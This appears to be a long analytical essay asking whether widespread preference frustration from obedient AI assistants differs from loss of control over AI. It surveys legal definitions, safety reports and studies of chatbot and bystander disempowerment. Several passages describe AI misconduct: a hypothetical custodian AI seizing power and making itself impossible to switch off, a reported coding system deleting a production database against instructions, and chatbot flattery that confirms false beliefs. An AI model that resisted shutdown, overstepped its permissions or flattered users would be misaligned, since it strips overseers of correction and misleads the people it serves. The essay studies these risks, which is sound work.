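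Even permanent frustration may not be enough for a catastrophe. If everyone forever loses a quarter of the value of each year, three quarters remains, which is much more than the "small part" of possible value that makes a future dismal in Bostrom's sense. The absolute loss would still be immense. Bostrom cautiously estimates that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, a total of 10<sup>18</sup> life-years. A quarter of that is nearly 800,000 times what eight billion people would lose by dying forty years early. By this measure, the loss would be a quarter as bad as extinction but worse than all the disasters in history combined.

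| Loss to each person | Duration | Global catastrophe? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of each year's value | 50 years | Doubtful | No |
| 25% | 50 years | Yes, if losses of this size add up | No |
| 25% | Forever | Yes, if losses of this size add up | Disputed |
| 90% | Forever | Yes | Yes |

The obedient-assistants case belongs in one of the first two rows, depending on how much the contest harms people. It would belong in the last row only if the contest ruined most of what makes life worth living and also became impossible to reform.

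### Other accounts of how AI could ruin a surviving world

Several writers on AI have argued that a focus on sudden disasters overlooks slower ones. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, lesser harms such as misinformation, lost privacy and economic instability gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but dangerous in total.

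The comparison fits the obedient assistants well, since no single rental application does noticeable harm. It also suggests why people might overlook the problem. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's view that a catastrophe is "a single decisive event", and it would be hard to say when the contest for flats became one. But her accumulative catastrophe still ends in collapse, whereas the contest can continue indefinitely while the economy grows. Widespread frustration might contribute to a collapse, for instance by making people give up on their institutions, but it would be bad even if it never did.

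The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes extinction, futures full of suffering, and futures in which people survive but lose their sense of meaning, perhaps because machines do everything better. The obedient-assistants case doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Everyone is alive, and the 80% might be in good spirits. They have plenty to strive for, and might even find the contest meaningful while wishing it would stop. But frustration can overlap with loss of meaning. If a carpenter wants people to need his work and finds that nobody does, his preference is frustrated and his life has less meaning.

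*Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that people who care about the long-term future should consider both whether humanity survives and how good the future will be if it does. In a simple model, the expected value of the future is the probability that humanity survives multiplied by the value of the future if it does. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving future would achieve 10% of its possible value, the expected value is 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while making a surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

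MacAskill's argument supports the claim that a peaceful and prosperous world can lose most of the value it might have had. But it only partly supports a focus on preferences, because people might get everything they want and still lose that value through a serious moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. Measuring a future against the best possible one can also set a very demanding standard. The EA Forum article notes that, for a classical utilitarian, a world in which everyone permanently lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries might count as a dystopia, since it could have contained so much more happiness. Few of its inhabitants would agree. Anyone who calls widespread frustration an existential catastrophe because it falls far short of the best possible future should be prepared to call many happy worlds existential catastrophes too.

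### Legal definitions of catastrophic and systemic risk

Lawmakers have had to define large-scale AI risk precisely enough for companies to act on it. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or to "more than one billion dollars" in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

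- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The obedient-assistants case fails every part of this test. Losing the chance of a flat is neither an injury nor damage to property. Fifty years of competition isn't a single incident, and the assistants do none of the three things on the list. An earlier draft required harm to more than 100 people, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, but the case would fail even if the threshold were one person.

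This doesn't mean that California's legislators considered widespread frustration and judged it harmless. A legal duty works best if a company can tell whether it applies, and deaths in a single incident are much easier to count and trace to one model than frustrated preferences.

The EU's AI Act uses a broader concept, "systemic risk", which it defines partly by foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by independent experts, explains how developers of the most advanced models can comply. The Commission describes it as voluntary. The Code's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The Act instead requires a "significant impact" on the EU market and effects that can spread "at scale across the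 value chain", meaning through the businesses and products that build on a model.

Developers who follow the Code must always assess four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, large cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They are also expected to look for other risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. The Code's examples include risks to economic security, public mental health and democratic processes. Under the Code, developers should consider whether a harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse. The Code also lists poor coordination between AI systems as a possible source of risk.

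Widespread frustration could plausibly count as a risk to society as a whole under these rules, but there are two obstacles. First, the Act covers only risks that are "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and fairly ordinary assistants might be enough to start a contest for flats. Second, each developer assesses its own models, but the harm comes from the combined actions of billions of assistants from many developers, so a developer could truthfully report that the contest would be just as fierce without its model.

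Developers can also easily neglect a risk that the Code doesn't name. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomes the Code's references to democratic processes and manipulation but argues that they are too vague to capture the risks to elections and civic participation. If the Code is too vague even about harms it mentions, developers are unlikely to look unprompted for a harm it leaves out.

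The closest match among the four mandatory risks is harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. This might cover assistants that deliberately persuaded their owners to enjoy the contest, but it would not cover assistants that only competed for flats, as their owners had asked.

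## How it differs from loss of control

Loss of control is one of the four mandatory risks in the EU's Code. Whether it covers the obedient-assistants case depends on what people are supposed to control. Most definitions concern control over AI systems, which people lose when they can no longer direct, correct or stop them. A broader definition concerns control over outcomes, which people lose when they can no longer set goals and reliably achieve them, whatever the cause.

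### Control over AI systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, uses "loss of control" for cases where at least one general-purpose AI system is under nobody's control and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot that ignores an instruction doesn't qualify, since its user can close it. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), similarly required that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

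*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) summarizes two forms of loss of control that the 2025 edition described. In the active form, AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it. In the passive form, people hand over important decisions because of competition or trust in the systems, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee in practice. The 2026 edition's section on loss of control covers only the active form. It discusses some scenarios similar to the passive form under a separate heading, as risks to human autonomy.

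The obedient-assistants case involves no active loss of control, but it could easily lead to a passive one. A landlord who receives ten thousand applications in a minute can't read them, so she will probably let her own assistant choose a tenant. She still oversees the decision if the assistant gives her a shortlist with reasons she can check, but not if the reasons are too complicated. The hypothetical case can assume she gets a shortlist she can check, but real landlords might not.

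The EU's Code describes loss of control more broadly than the 2025 report does, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, point out that this has arguably happened already, when a coding system wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. That incident might count under the Code, but not under the 2025 report's definition, because people easily regained control.

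Stix and colleagues tried to sort out such disagreements by reviewing 130 works on the effects of future AI. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and only 12 of these were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic cost. They placed the 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both keeping the AI system from doing more damage and halting the damage already under way. They then distinguished three degrees:

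- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as when humanity goes extinct.

Separate axes for severity and persistence are useful because a condition can be mild but permanent, or terrible but brief. However, Stix and colleagues use one estimate of economic cost as a stand-in for both, so every scenario falls on a diagonal line and the graph can't show either combination. The obedient-assistants case would probably score low on both axes because output is high, even though the contest has lasted fifty years. They also leave out human disempowerment, which they consider too uncertain, and any good outcomes of losing control, so their scheme isn't designed to show whether people could lose control and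 still get what they want.

### Control over outcomes

Chin and colleagues think that discussions of AI focus too much on whether people can constrain it and too little on what people want to achieve. Constraining AI may not be enough to achieve those goals, just as a good harvest won't feed a farmer who can't cook. By their full definition, people are in control if they can set "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that someone wants.

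Under these conditions, being unable to travel faster than light isn't a lack of control, because that goal isn't attainable. A lottery winner didn't control the draw, because she couldn't have won it reliably. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does. A person, a company or a whole country can set the goals.

Chin and colleagues argue that being in control requires four things:

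- The ability to set goals and to change them later.
- A working loop of observing the world, deciding what to do and acting.
- Enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way.
- Goals that don't work against one another.

The obedient-assistants case fails mainly on the last of these. Each owner's attempt to get a flat works against everybody else's, and together the attempts prolong a contest that most owners don't want. So people lack control over the outcome even though every off switch works. Chin and colleagues accept such results, since they think AI can make people lose control simply by disrupting their lives.

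They also insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A tenant in the story controls her assistant and perhaps her evenings, while the 80% don't control how society allocates flats. It is less clear that the 80% lost this control, since they may never have had it. Before the assistants arrived, a single state could perhaps have allocated school places by lottery without putting its residents at a disadvantage elsewhere. If so, the 80% have lost some control. If states were already stuck in a similar race, the assistants only worsened a lack of control that already existed.

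### Four possible futures

People can keep or lose control over AI systems, and their important preferences can be mostly satisfied or mostly frustrated. That gives four combinations:

| | Preferences mostly satisfied | Preferences mostly frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| **People control the AI systems** | States agree on the caps and lotteries, and the assistants keep obeying their owners | The obedient-assistants case |
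| **People have lost control of the AI systems** | A benevolent custodian runs the world and nobody can remove it | An AI system seizes farmland and power stations for its own project, leaving people poor and crowded |

The two cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right are the familiar cases, in which control and satisfaction are either both present or both absent. The other two cells are harder to classify.

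In the custodian case, a group of governments builds an AI system to stop a pandemic. It stops the pandemic, then takes over the power grids, courts and armies, and makes sure nobody can switch it off, correct it or replace it. But it treats people well. It introduces the caps and lotteries, regularly asks people what they would like to change, and makes any change most of them want, except one that would let them remove the system. After fifty years, 90% of people prefer its arrangements for housing, schools, work and health care to any feasible alternative.

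This is an extreme version of what Yampolskiy calls delegated control, in which a system acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for instructions. According to Uuk and colleagues, he thinks that delegating all decisions this way would amount to losing control. The custodian case also meets the 2026 report's definition, because nobody controls the system or can regain control of it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adds that an irreversible loss of control won't always lead to extinction or catastrophe, but that the expected result is still worse than ideal, ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalization of humanity.

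### The argument that they are distinct

The two unfamiliar cases support a simple argument:

1. Two outcomes differ in kind if each can occur without the other.
2. People can keep control while most of their important preferences are frustrated.
3. People can lose control while most of their important preferences are satisfied.
4. So widespread preference frustration and loss of control differ in kind.

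Premise 1 is true only if "differ in kind" means very little. A fever and a cough are different symptoms because each can occur without the other, but the same infection often causes both, and a doctor may treat them together. Even if premises 2 and 3 are true, they don't show that frustration and loss of control have different causes or call for different responses.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "control" means. If it means control over AI systems, the obedient-assistants case supports the premise. Someone could object that people can stop any one assistant but not all of them, because an owner who switches hers off loses the next flat, and a state that acts alone to restrict them puts itself at too great a disadvantage. That seriously limits what people can do together, but the AI systems are still under control because each one does what its owner says. Similarly, a country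 whose drivers can't agree on a speed limit hasn't lost control of its cars in the way it would if the brakes failed.

On Chin and colleagues' definition, the obedient-assistants case no longer supports premise 2, because people who can't reach their goals aren't in control. A defender of the premise would have to find people who could get what they want but don't. Suppose most residents of a town dislike its one-way system and could abolish it by a simple vote, but each wrongly believes that the others like it, so nobody calls the vote. Such cases are possible but fragile, since a single conversation between residents could end this one. When most people go for decades without something important to them, it is usually because they can't get it. On this broad definition, widespread frustration will nearly always involve a lack of control, whether or not people ever had control.

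Another weakness of premise 3 is that people may want to be in control. Suppose 60% of people under the custodian like its policies but would prefer it to have an off switch. If this matters to them, an important preference of theirs is frustrated, and nothing else the custodian gives them can satisfy it. They are a majority, so their frustration is widespread by the working definition, and the custodian case belongs in the bottom right cell of the table.

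This frustration is avoidable because the custodian could easily build the switch itself, even if it is too powerful for anyone else to install one. Similarly, the frustration of the 80% is avoidable although states refuse to agree. If the custodian's power made the frustration unavoidable, a tyrant could reduce avoidable frustration simply by becoming impossible to overthrow.

A better defence of premise 3 is to change the population. Suppose 85% of people would rather the custodian had no off switch, because they fear whoever controlled the switch could become a dictator. The custodian hasn't manipulated these people, and they know the facts. They have lost control of the AI system and are satisfied even with that. Premise 3 claims only that this is possible, so one coherent case is enough.

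However, the case is weak evidence about what is likely. If most people actually want humans to remain in charge, any lasting loss of control over AI systems would frustrate most people on at least one important matter. Loss of control would then be one of several causes of widespread frustration. Chin and colleagues' definition suggests almost the reverse, that frustration is a sign that people lack control. Either category can include most of the other, depending on how broadly we define control and what people want.

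### Being able to get something and getting it

Anna and Ben both want soup, and both get it. Anna's canteen serves one dish a day, and today it is soup. Ben orders his from a menu of twenty dishes. If they had wanted fish, only Ben would have got it.

Satisfaction depends only on the preference a person actually has. Control depends also on what would have happened if the person had set a different goal. If *G* is the set of attainable goals that someone might set, we can write the main part of Chin and colleagues' definition as

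$$P(g \text{ comes about} \mid \text{the person sets } g) \geq r \quad \text{for every } g \in G$$

where *r* is the reliability that the matter calls for, which they leave to the context. Their condition about foregone conclusions adds that *g* must not be certain to come about anyway. Ben meets the standard for all twenty dishes. Anna doesn't meet it even for soup, because the canteen would have served soup whatever she wanted.

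A custodian could be like the canteen, working out what people want and providing it without asking. People would then be satisfied but wouldn't control the outcome. It could also be like the restaurant, waiting for instructions and reliably carrying them out, which would let people set many goals and achieve them. Chin and colleagues explicitly allow that people might keep control of the things they care about without direct control over AI systems. The custodian described above works mostly like the restaurant, since it makes the changes people ask for, except changes to who is in charge.

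That exception matters even to people who are content, because circumstances change. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the custodian's aims drift away from what people want. The chance that this happens at least once in a century is about 63%:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

People who could correct or replace the custodian might have only a few bad years after it drifted. Without that ability they might never recover, and the frustration would then last as long as the custodian did. A survey taken the day before the drift would show high satisfaction in both cases.

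### What people lose besides satisfaction

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three ways in which AI systems that seize power could disempower people: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

Domination is illegitimate power over someone. Having power over people means being able to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Such power can be legitimate, as in an example Bales borrows of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their good. Bales also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that a power can dominate people even if nobody ever uses it. One plausible test of illegitimacy is whether the holder could use the power against people's interests or without responding to them.

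The custodian fails this test. It listens to people because it chooses to, and they could do nothing if it stopped. Bales also mentions a view that power used for people's benefit isn't domination. On that view, the custodian might be no worse than the coach, though the comparison isn't quite fair because basketball players can leave the team.

Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a flourishing life, including their ability to get food and shelter, form friendships and do things they find meaningful. The custodian probably increases this ability for most people. The obedient assistants reduce it for some, such as a couple who want children but never get a large enough home, or a father who spends every weekend managing his daughter's school file. So by this measure, people may be worse off with AI systems they control than with one they don't.

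Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Under the custodian, people influence policy only as long as it lets them, and they have no say in who governs. Bales describes a larger-scale example in which people keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build their own civilization. He concedes that some would deny these people are disempowered. He thinks it is hard to settle whether the word applies without deciding whether their situation is undesirable.

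The obedient-assistants case is hard to classify under this idea. Bales describes disenfranchisement as AI systems taking over the key role in deciding how society develops, which the assistants don't do. But he also says humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that people lack influence over civilization's shape, and the 80% have very little influence over how the contest develops. Nobody has taken the influence they lack, however. Bales notes that many AI systems with limited goals might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to, but he leaves such combined effects for other work.

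A count of frustrated preferences doesn't reliably capture any of these losses. People under the custodian may not mind being dominated, and then their domination would add nothing to the count. They have still lost something if living by their own choices is good for them whether or not they want to, but not if a strict preference-satisfaction theory is correct.

Losing control isn't always bad, either. Bales points out that a cruel dictator losing control over society is very different from a society losing democratic control. If the custodian had replaced a dictator, most people would have lost no political influence and gained a fair chance at a flat. They would have as strong a claim to govern themselves as before, but it would be odd to say that the custodian had taken self-government from them.

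### Distinct in concept, in cause and in response

Widespread preference frustration and loss of control are distinct in concept if one can occur without the other. They are distinct in cause if different things bring them about, and distinct in response if people would have to watch for different signs or act differently.

Widespread preference frustration and loss of control are distinct concepts under every definition considered here. The difference is large if control means control over AI systems, because the examples of the obedient assistants and the custodian are enough to show it. It is much smaller under Chin and colleagues' definition, where the only remaining difference is between being able to get something and getting it, as in the examples of Anna's soup and the town that never holds its vote.

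The two outcomes overlap more in their causes than in their concepts. The 2026 report says that for an active loss of control, AI systems would need the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use it, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. The EU's Code has a similar list of possible sources, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a system's goals. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the list in full. The assistants, however, do none of these things. Stix and colleagues trace loss of control to misalignment or some other malfunction, whereas the assistants work properly.

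Competition can still contribute to both outcomes. The 2026 report observes that the hope of a lasting advantage from early adoption influences how companies deploy AI, and that competition may push them to spend less on safeguards. The same competition could give every household an assistant and put a less reliable system in charge of the electricity grid. The overlap is greatest for a passive loss of control, because competition is one reason people hand over decisions. In the landlord's case, the flood of applications frustrates tenants and also makes her rely on a choice she may be unable to check. On Chin and colleagues' definition, the frustration often has no separate cause, because people stay frustrated when they cannot reach their shared goal.

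The two problems call for mostly practical differences in response. Researchers look for signs of an active loss of control by testing whether AI systems deceive people, evade monitoring, resist shutdown or copy themselves to other computers. Uuk and colleagues review 19 studies of properties like these. The assistants in the story would pass all such tests, and a better off switch would not help the 80%. To find out about the 80%, someone would have to ask people how they rank the available arrangements. But someone who asked only that question might approve of the custodian.

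Some remedies could still serve both purposes. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. A cap on rental applications would also limit permissions, but their rule wouldn't produce one, because the number of applications an assistant needs to send depends on how many the others send. It might need to send fifty this year and five hundred the next. A useful cap would have to apply to everyone at once.

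| Definition of loss of control | Distinct in concept? | Distinct in cause? | Distinct in response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active form, the focus of the 2026 report | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Passive form, as in the 2025 report | Yes | Only slightly | Partly |
| Stix and colleagues' three degrees | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, though limits on permissions can help with both |
| Chin and colleagues' setting and achieving of goals | Yes, but narrowly | Rarely | Only slightly |

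### The case for a single category

There are still good reasons to treat widespread frustration as a kind of loss of control. Most people who worry about losing control of AI presumably fear that they will no longer be able to get food, keep their freedom or protect their children, and don't care about off switches for their own sake. It may not matter much to them whether a rogue machine or a contest between obedient ones causes this.

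The boundary may also blur in practice. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from publicly available information, describes loss of control as a matter of degree. It discusses an account of gradual disempowerment in which people can lose control by becoming dependent on AI and being displaced from the systems that govern their lives. An owner who depends on an assistant too much to switch it off is some way along that path. If the two outcomes are treated as separate categories, one agency might study the AI systems and another might study housing, and neither might notice that the landlords can no longer check their assistants' choices. Regulators also already list loss of control as a risk, while hardly anyone is responsible for preference frustration.

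However, a single category would make the term "loss of control" much less useful. One practitioner whom *Signals in the Noise* quotes complains that the term already covers a "very wide spectrum" of phenomena, and Chin and colleagues' definition widens it further. They acknowledge that the potential for loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time. Their examples of how AI can affect control include an Air Canada chatbot that gave customers discounts against company policy. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions will encourage people to raise false alarms about lesser events, making others sceptical of the whole subject. A warning about loss of control would be hard to act on if it could mean an unauthorised discount, a housing market that most people dislike or an AI system that has taken control of the army.

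The broad definition also gives a trivial answer to the important question of whether keeping control of AI would prevent widespread frustration, because it counts anyone who can't get what they want as having lost control. If control over AI systems is treated separately, the question is open, and the obedient-assistants case suggests that the answer is no. Anyone who prefers a single category can avoid this problem by calling it loss of control over outcomes and recording separately whether people can still direct, correct and stop their AI systems.

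## Whether it requires AI that disobeys its users

Widespread preference frustration doesn't logically require AI that disobeys its users. In the obedient-assistants case, every assistant does what its owner intends, yet most people never get the arrangement they want. That case is hypothetical, and a collective trap is only one way obedience can frustrate preferences. An obedient system can also act against its own user's lasting preferences, serve its user at a bystander's expense, or carry out the wishes of a few people whose aims most others reject. Researchers have some evidence about how chatbots affect their users and how simulated assistants affect bystanders, but the worry about powerful minorities rests mostly on argument.

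### Six things an assistant could follow

Paul has a weak heart and has decided to eat less salt. One icy evening he tells his AI assistant, "Get me the soup from Rossi's as fast as possible." What happens next depends on what the assistant's developers designed it to follow. Gabriel distinguishes six possibilities, and in Paul's case each has a different result:

| The assistant follows | Meaning | What Paul gets |
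|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he tells it to do | The soup, from a private courier who charges $90 |
| Intentions | What he means it to do | The soup, by the fastest ordinary delivery |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | The soup and a bag of salted crisps, which he added to his last thirty orders |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | A different soup, because his favourite has far more salt than he thinks |
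| Interests | What is objectively best for him | The dinner his doctor would choose, whether or not he likes it |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or his society sees it | Nothing until the roads are safe for the courier |

Following Paul's intentions is better than following his instructions, because he never meant to spend $90. But an assistant that follows his intentions still brings him the salt. If he cares more about his heart than about tonight's soup, the assistant frustrates his more important preference by doing exactly what he meant. The doctor's dinner would protect his heart but frustrate his wish for soup.

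Gabriel finds a problem with each alternative to intentions. Revealed preferences include those of addicts and of people who care too little about their own future. Informed preferences can still be harmful, since a person can know all the facts, reason well and want to hurt someone. Interests leave out other people's claims, since stealing may be in someone's interest. Appealing to values doesn't settle which values to choose or who should choose them.

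Gabriel nevertheless favours values, or principles based on them, partly because they can combine the other five. One of his examples is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to do as they wish unless they harm somebody else. An assistant that followed it would let Paul have his salt but wait for the ice to melt. Gabriel concludes that there may be reasons to limit the role of intentions, however good AI becomes at following them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and treat preferences only as evidence of a person's values, so Paul's order and his resolution about salt would both be clues to what he cares about.

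### When a request conflicts with the user's own lasting preferences

People also ask chatbots about more serious matters than Paul's soup, such as what to say to a partner or whether to leave one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

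A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. For example, a woman might be deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic growth above nature, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

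A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers had each conversation rated for its *potential* to disempower the user in each of these three ways, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. For actions, the rating was mild if the user sought advice but stayed in charge ("should I send this now?"), moderate if the user regularly handed over significant decisions, and severe if the user handed over many decisions in several parts of life. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest.

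Severe potential was rare. Its most common form, the potential to distort beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind. The other two forms were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Personal topics carried more risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

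Users seemed to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

However, approval fell well below average when a transcript contained signs, often including regret, that the user had actually acted against their own values. Some people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then told Claude things like "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't discovered the mistake. Users who give a thumbs up may therefore just not have run into a problem yet.

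The regretted messages are the best examples of AI frustrating users' preferences by obeying them. The user asked for a message, meant to send it and got it, but also had a lasting preference for speaking honestly to the people they love. The distorted beliefs are less convincing examples. A man who asks "am I crazy?" presumably wants a true answer, so a chatbot that confirms his theory about secret surveillance hasn't done what he meant. This kind of flattery was the most common way conversations risked distorting beliefs. The largest category of severe cases therefore consists partly of AI systems failing to follow their users' intentions.

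The study also can't show how many people ended up worse off. Sharma and colleagues point out that doctors have the potential to disempower patients, but most don't. Signs of actual harm appeared in only 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and few people return to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice. The model's ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but rating every conversation "mild" would also come within one level of every human rating except "severe".

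More fundamentally, disempowerment in this sense differs from frustration. Sharma and colleagues describe someone who wants deep friendships, sees her situation clearly and makes every effort, but has none because the people she likes live far away. They don't count her as disempowered, though her preference is frustrated. The 80% in the obedient-assistants case are like her, so someone surveying their conversations with their assistants might find nothing wrong.

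Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a system that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit answers that take over the user's decisions. They generated 32 answers to each and found that choosing by the model's scores hardly changed how often the chosen answers were disempowering. This kind of training therefore might not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't reliably correct it.

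Social media allows a more direct comparison between what people respond to and what they say they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 American users of Twitter in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the person was to reply, share, linger and so on. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

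People rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. Researchers usually consider a difference of 0.2 small. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the other set. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and its choices made people feel worse about their political opponents. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. On politics, then, the algorithm held people's attention with tweets they said they didn't want.

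The researchers also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's feed, but mainly because fewer came from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. This suggests that following stated preferences could frustrate any preference people have for a better-informed or less divided society. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a real feed built this way might do better.

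The study covers one site at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. Whether the algorithm was obedient is also debatable. If its user is the person scrolling, the algorithm followed that person's revealed preferences without receiving a request. If the user is the company that directed it, the algorithm did what the company intended, and the person scrolling was more like a bystander. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the feeds of 715 Americans on the same site, now called X. They too argue that engagement is at best an indirect guide to the values people say they hold.

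Neither line of research shows that most people fail to get something important. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that a system can give people what they ask for or click on, and earn their approval, while working against something they care about more.

### Serving the user at a bystander's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) introduces the term "bystander disempowerment" with the example of an AI assistant that keeps a manager's calendar tidy by booking the best meeting rooms weeks ahead. Her colleagues can no longer find a room, though the assistant has no instruction to obstruct them and may have no information about what they need.

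They measure it with "empowerment", an established measure of how much influence someone's actions have on what happens next:

$$E = I(A_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

Here *s* is the present situation, *A* is the person's actions over the next *H* steps, and *S<sub>H</sub>* is the situation after those steps. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions helps to predict that final situation. Suppose a bystander in a hallway is equally likely to try either of two doors. If they lead to different rooms, her choice determines where she ends up, and her empowerment is one bit. If an assistant has left boxes in front of both doors, she stays in the hallway whichever she tries, and her empowerment is zero.

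Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over time, giving later moments less weight. They count an assistant trained to help the user as disempowering the bystander if her total is lower with that assistant than with one that acts at random.

They then prove a condition under which this must happen. Some of the assistant's moves increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's by at least an amount δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant makes such moves than the random one does, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else it does. She ends up with less empowerment whenever

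$$\eta\,\delta > \varepsilon$$

If the trained assistant makes ten extra moves of this kind, and each takes at least half a bit from her, she loses at least five bits. Gains elsewhere of up to three bits can't offset that, so she ends up worse off. The proof is little more than arithmetic, but it shows that the outcome depends on which moves the assistant chooses as well as on the layout of the building.

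To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues generated 400 small grid worlds of five squares by five, with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walk towards a goal, and a new goal appears when they reach it. The assistant helps the user by moving boxes. The researchers trained assistants with two different objectives. One was to maximize the user's empowerment, and the other was to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

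| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximize the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective that comes closer to following the user's intentions was worse for the bystander in every row, although the difference is statistically significant only in the last two. When the assistant that served the user's goal could freeze the bystander, it repeatedly froze her as she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that her movements acted as noise in its estimate of what the user wanted. The other assistant already accounted for her moving at random, so it had less to gain from freezing her. More powerful assistants weren't always worse for bystanders,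 which suggests that a better objective could let a capable assistant help its user with less harm to others.

These results show that an assistant can harm bystanders without malice or disobedience, but the percentages are weak evidence about the real world. People on a five-by-five grid are forced into each other's way, and the simulated bystander never complains, adapts or gets an assistant of her own. The comparison with a random assistant also inflates some of the results. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves her there because the user never needs that square. A random assistant would sometimes free her by accident, so leaving her there counts as disempowerment, even though she would have been just as stuck with no assistant.

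Empowerment also measures influence rather than satisfaction, and the two can differ, as they did with Anna's soup. A bystander can be happy in her corner with zero empowerment, and one who can reach every square except the one she wants may still have plenty of it.

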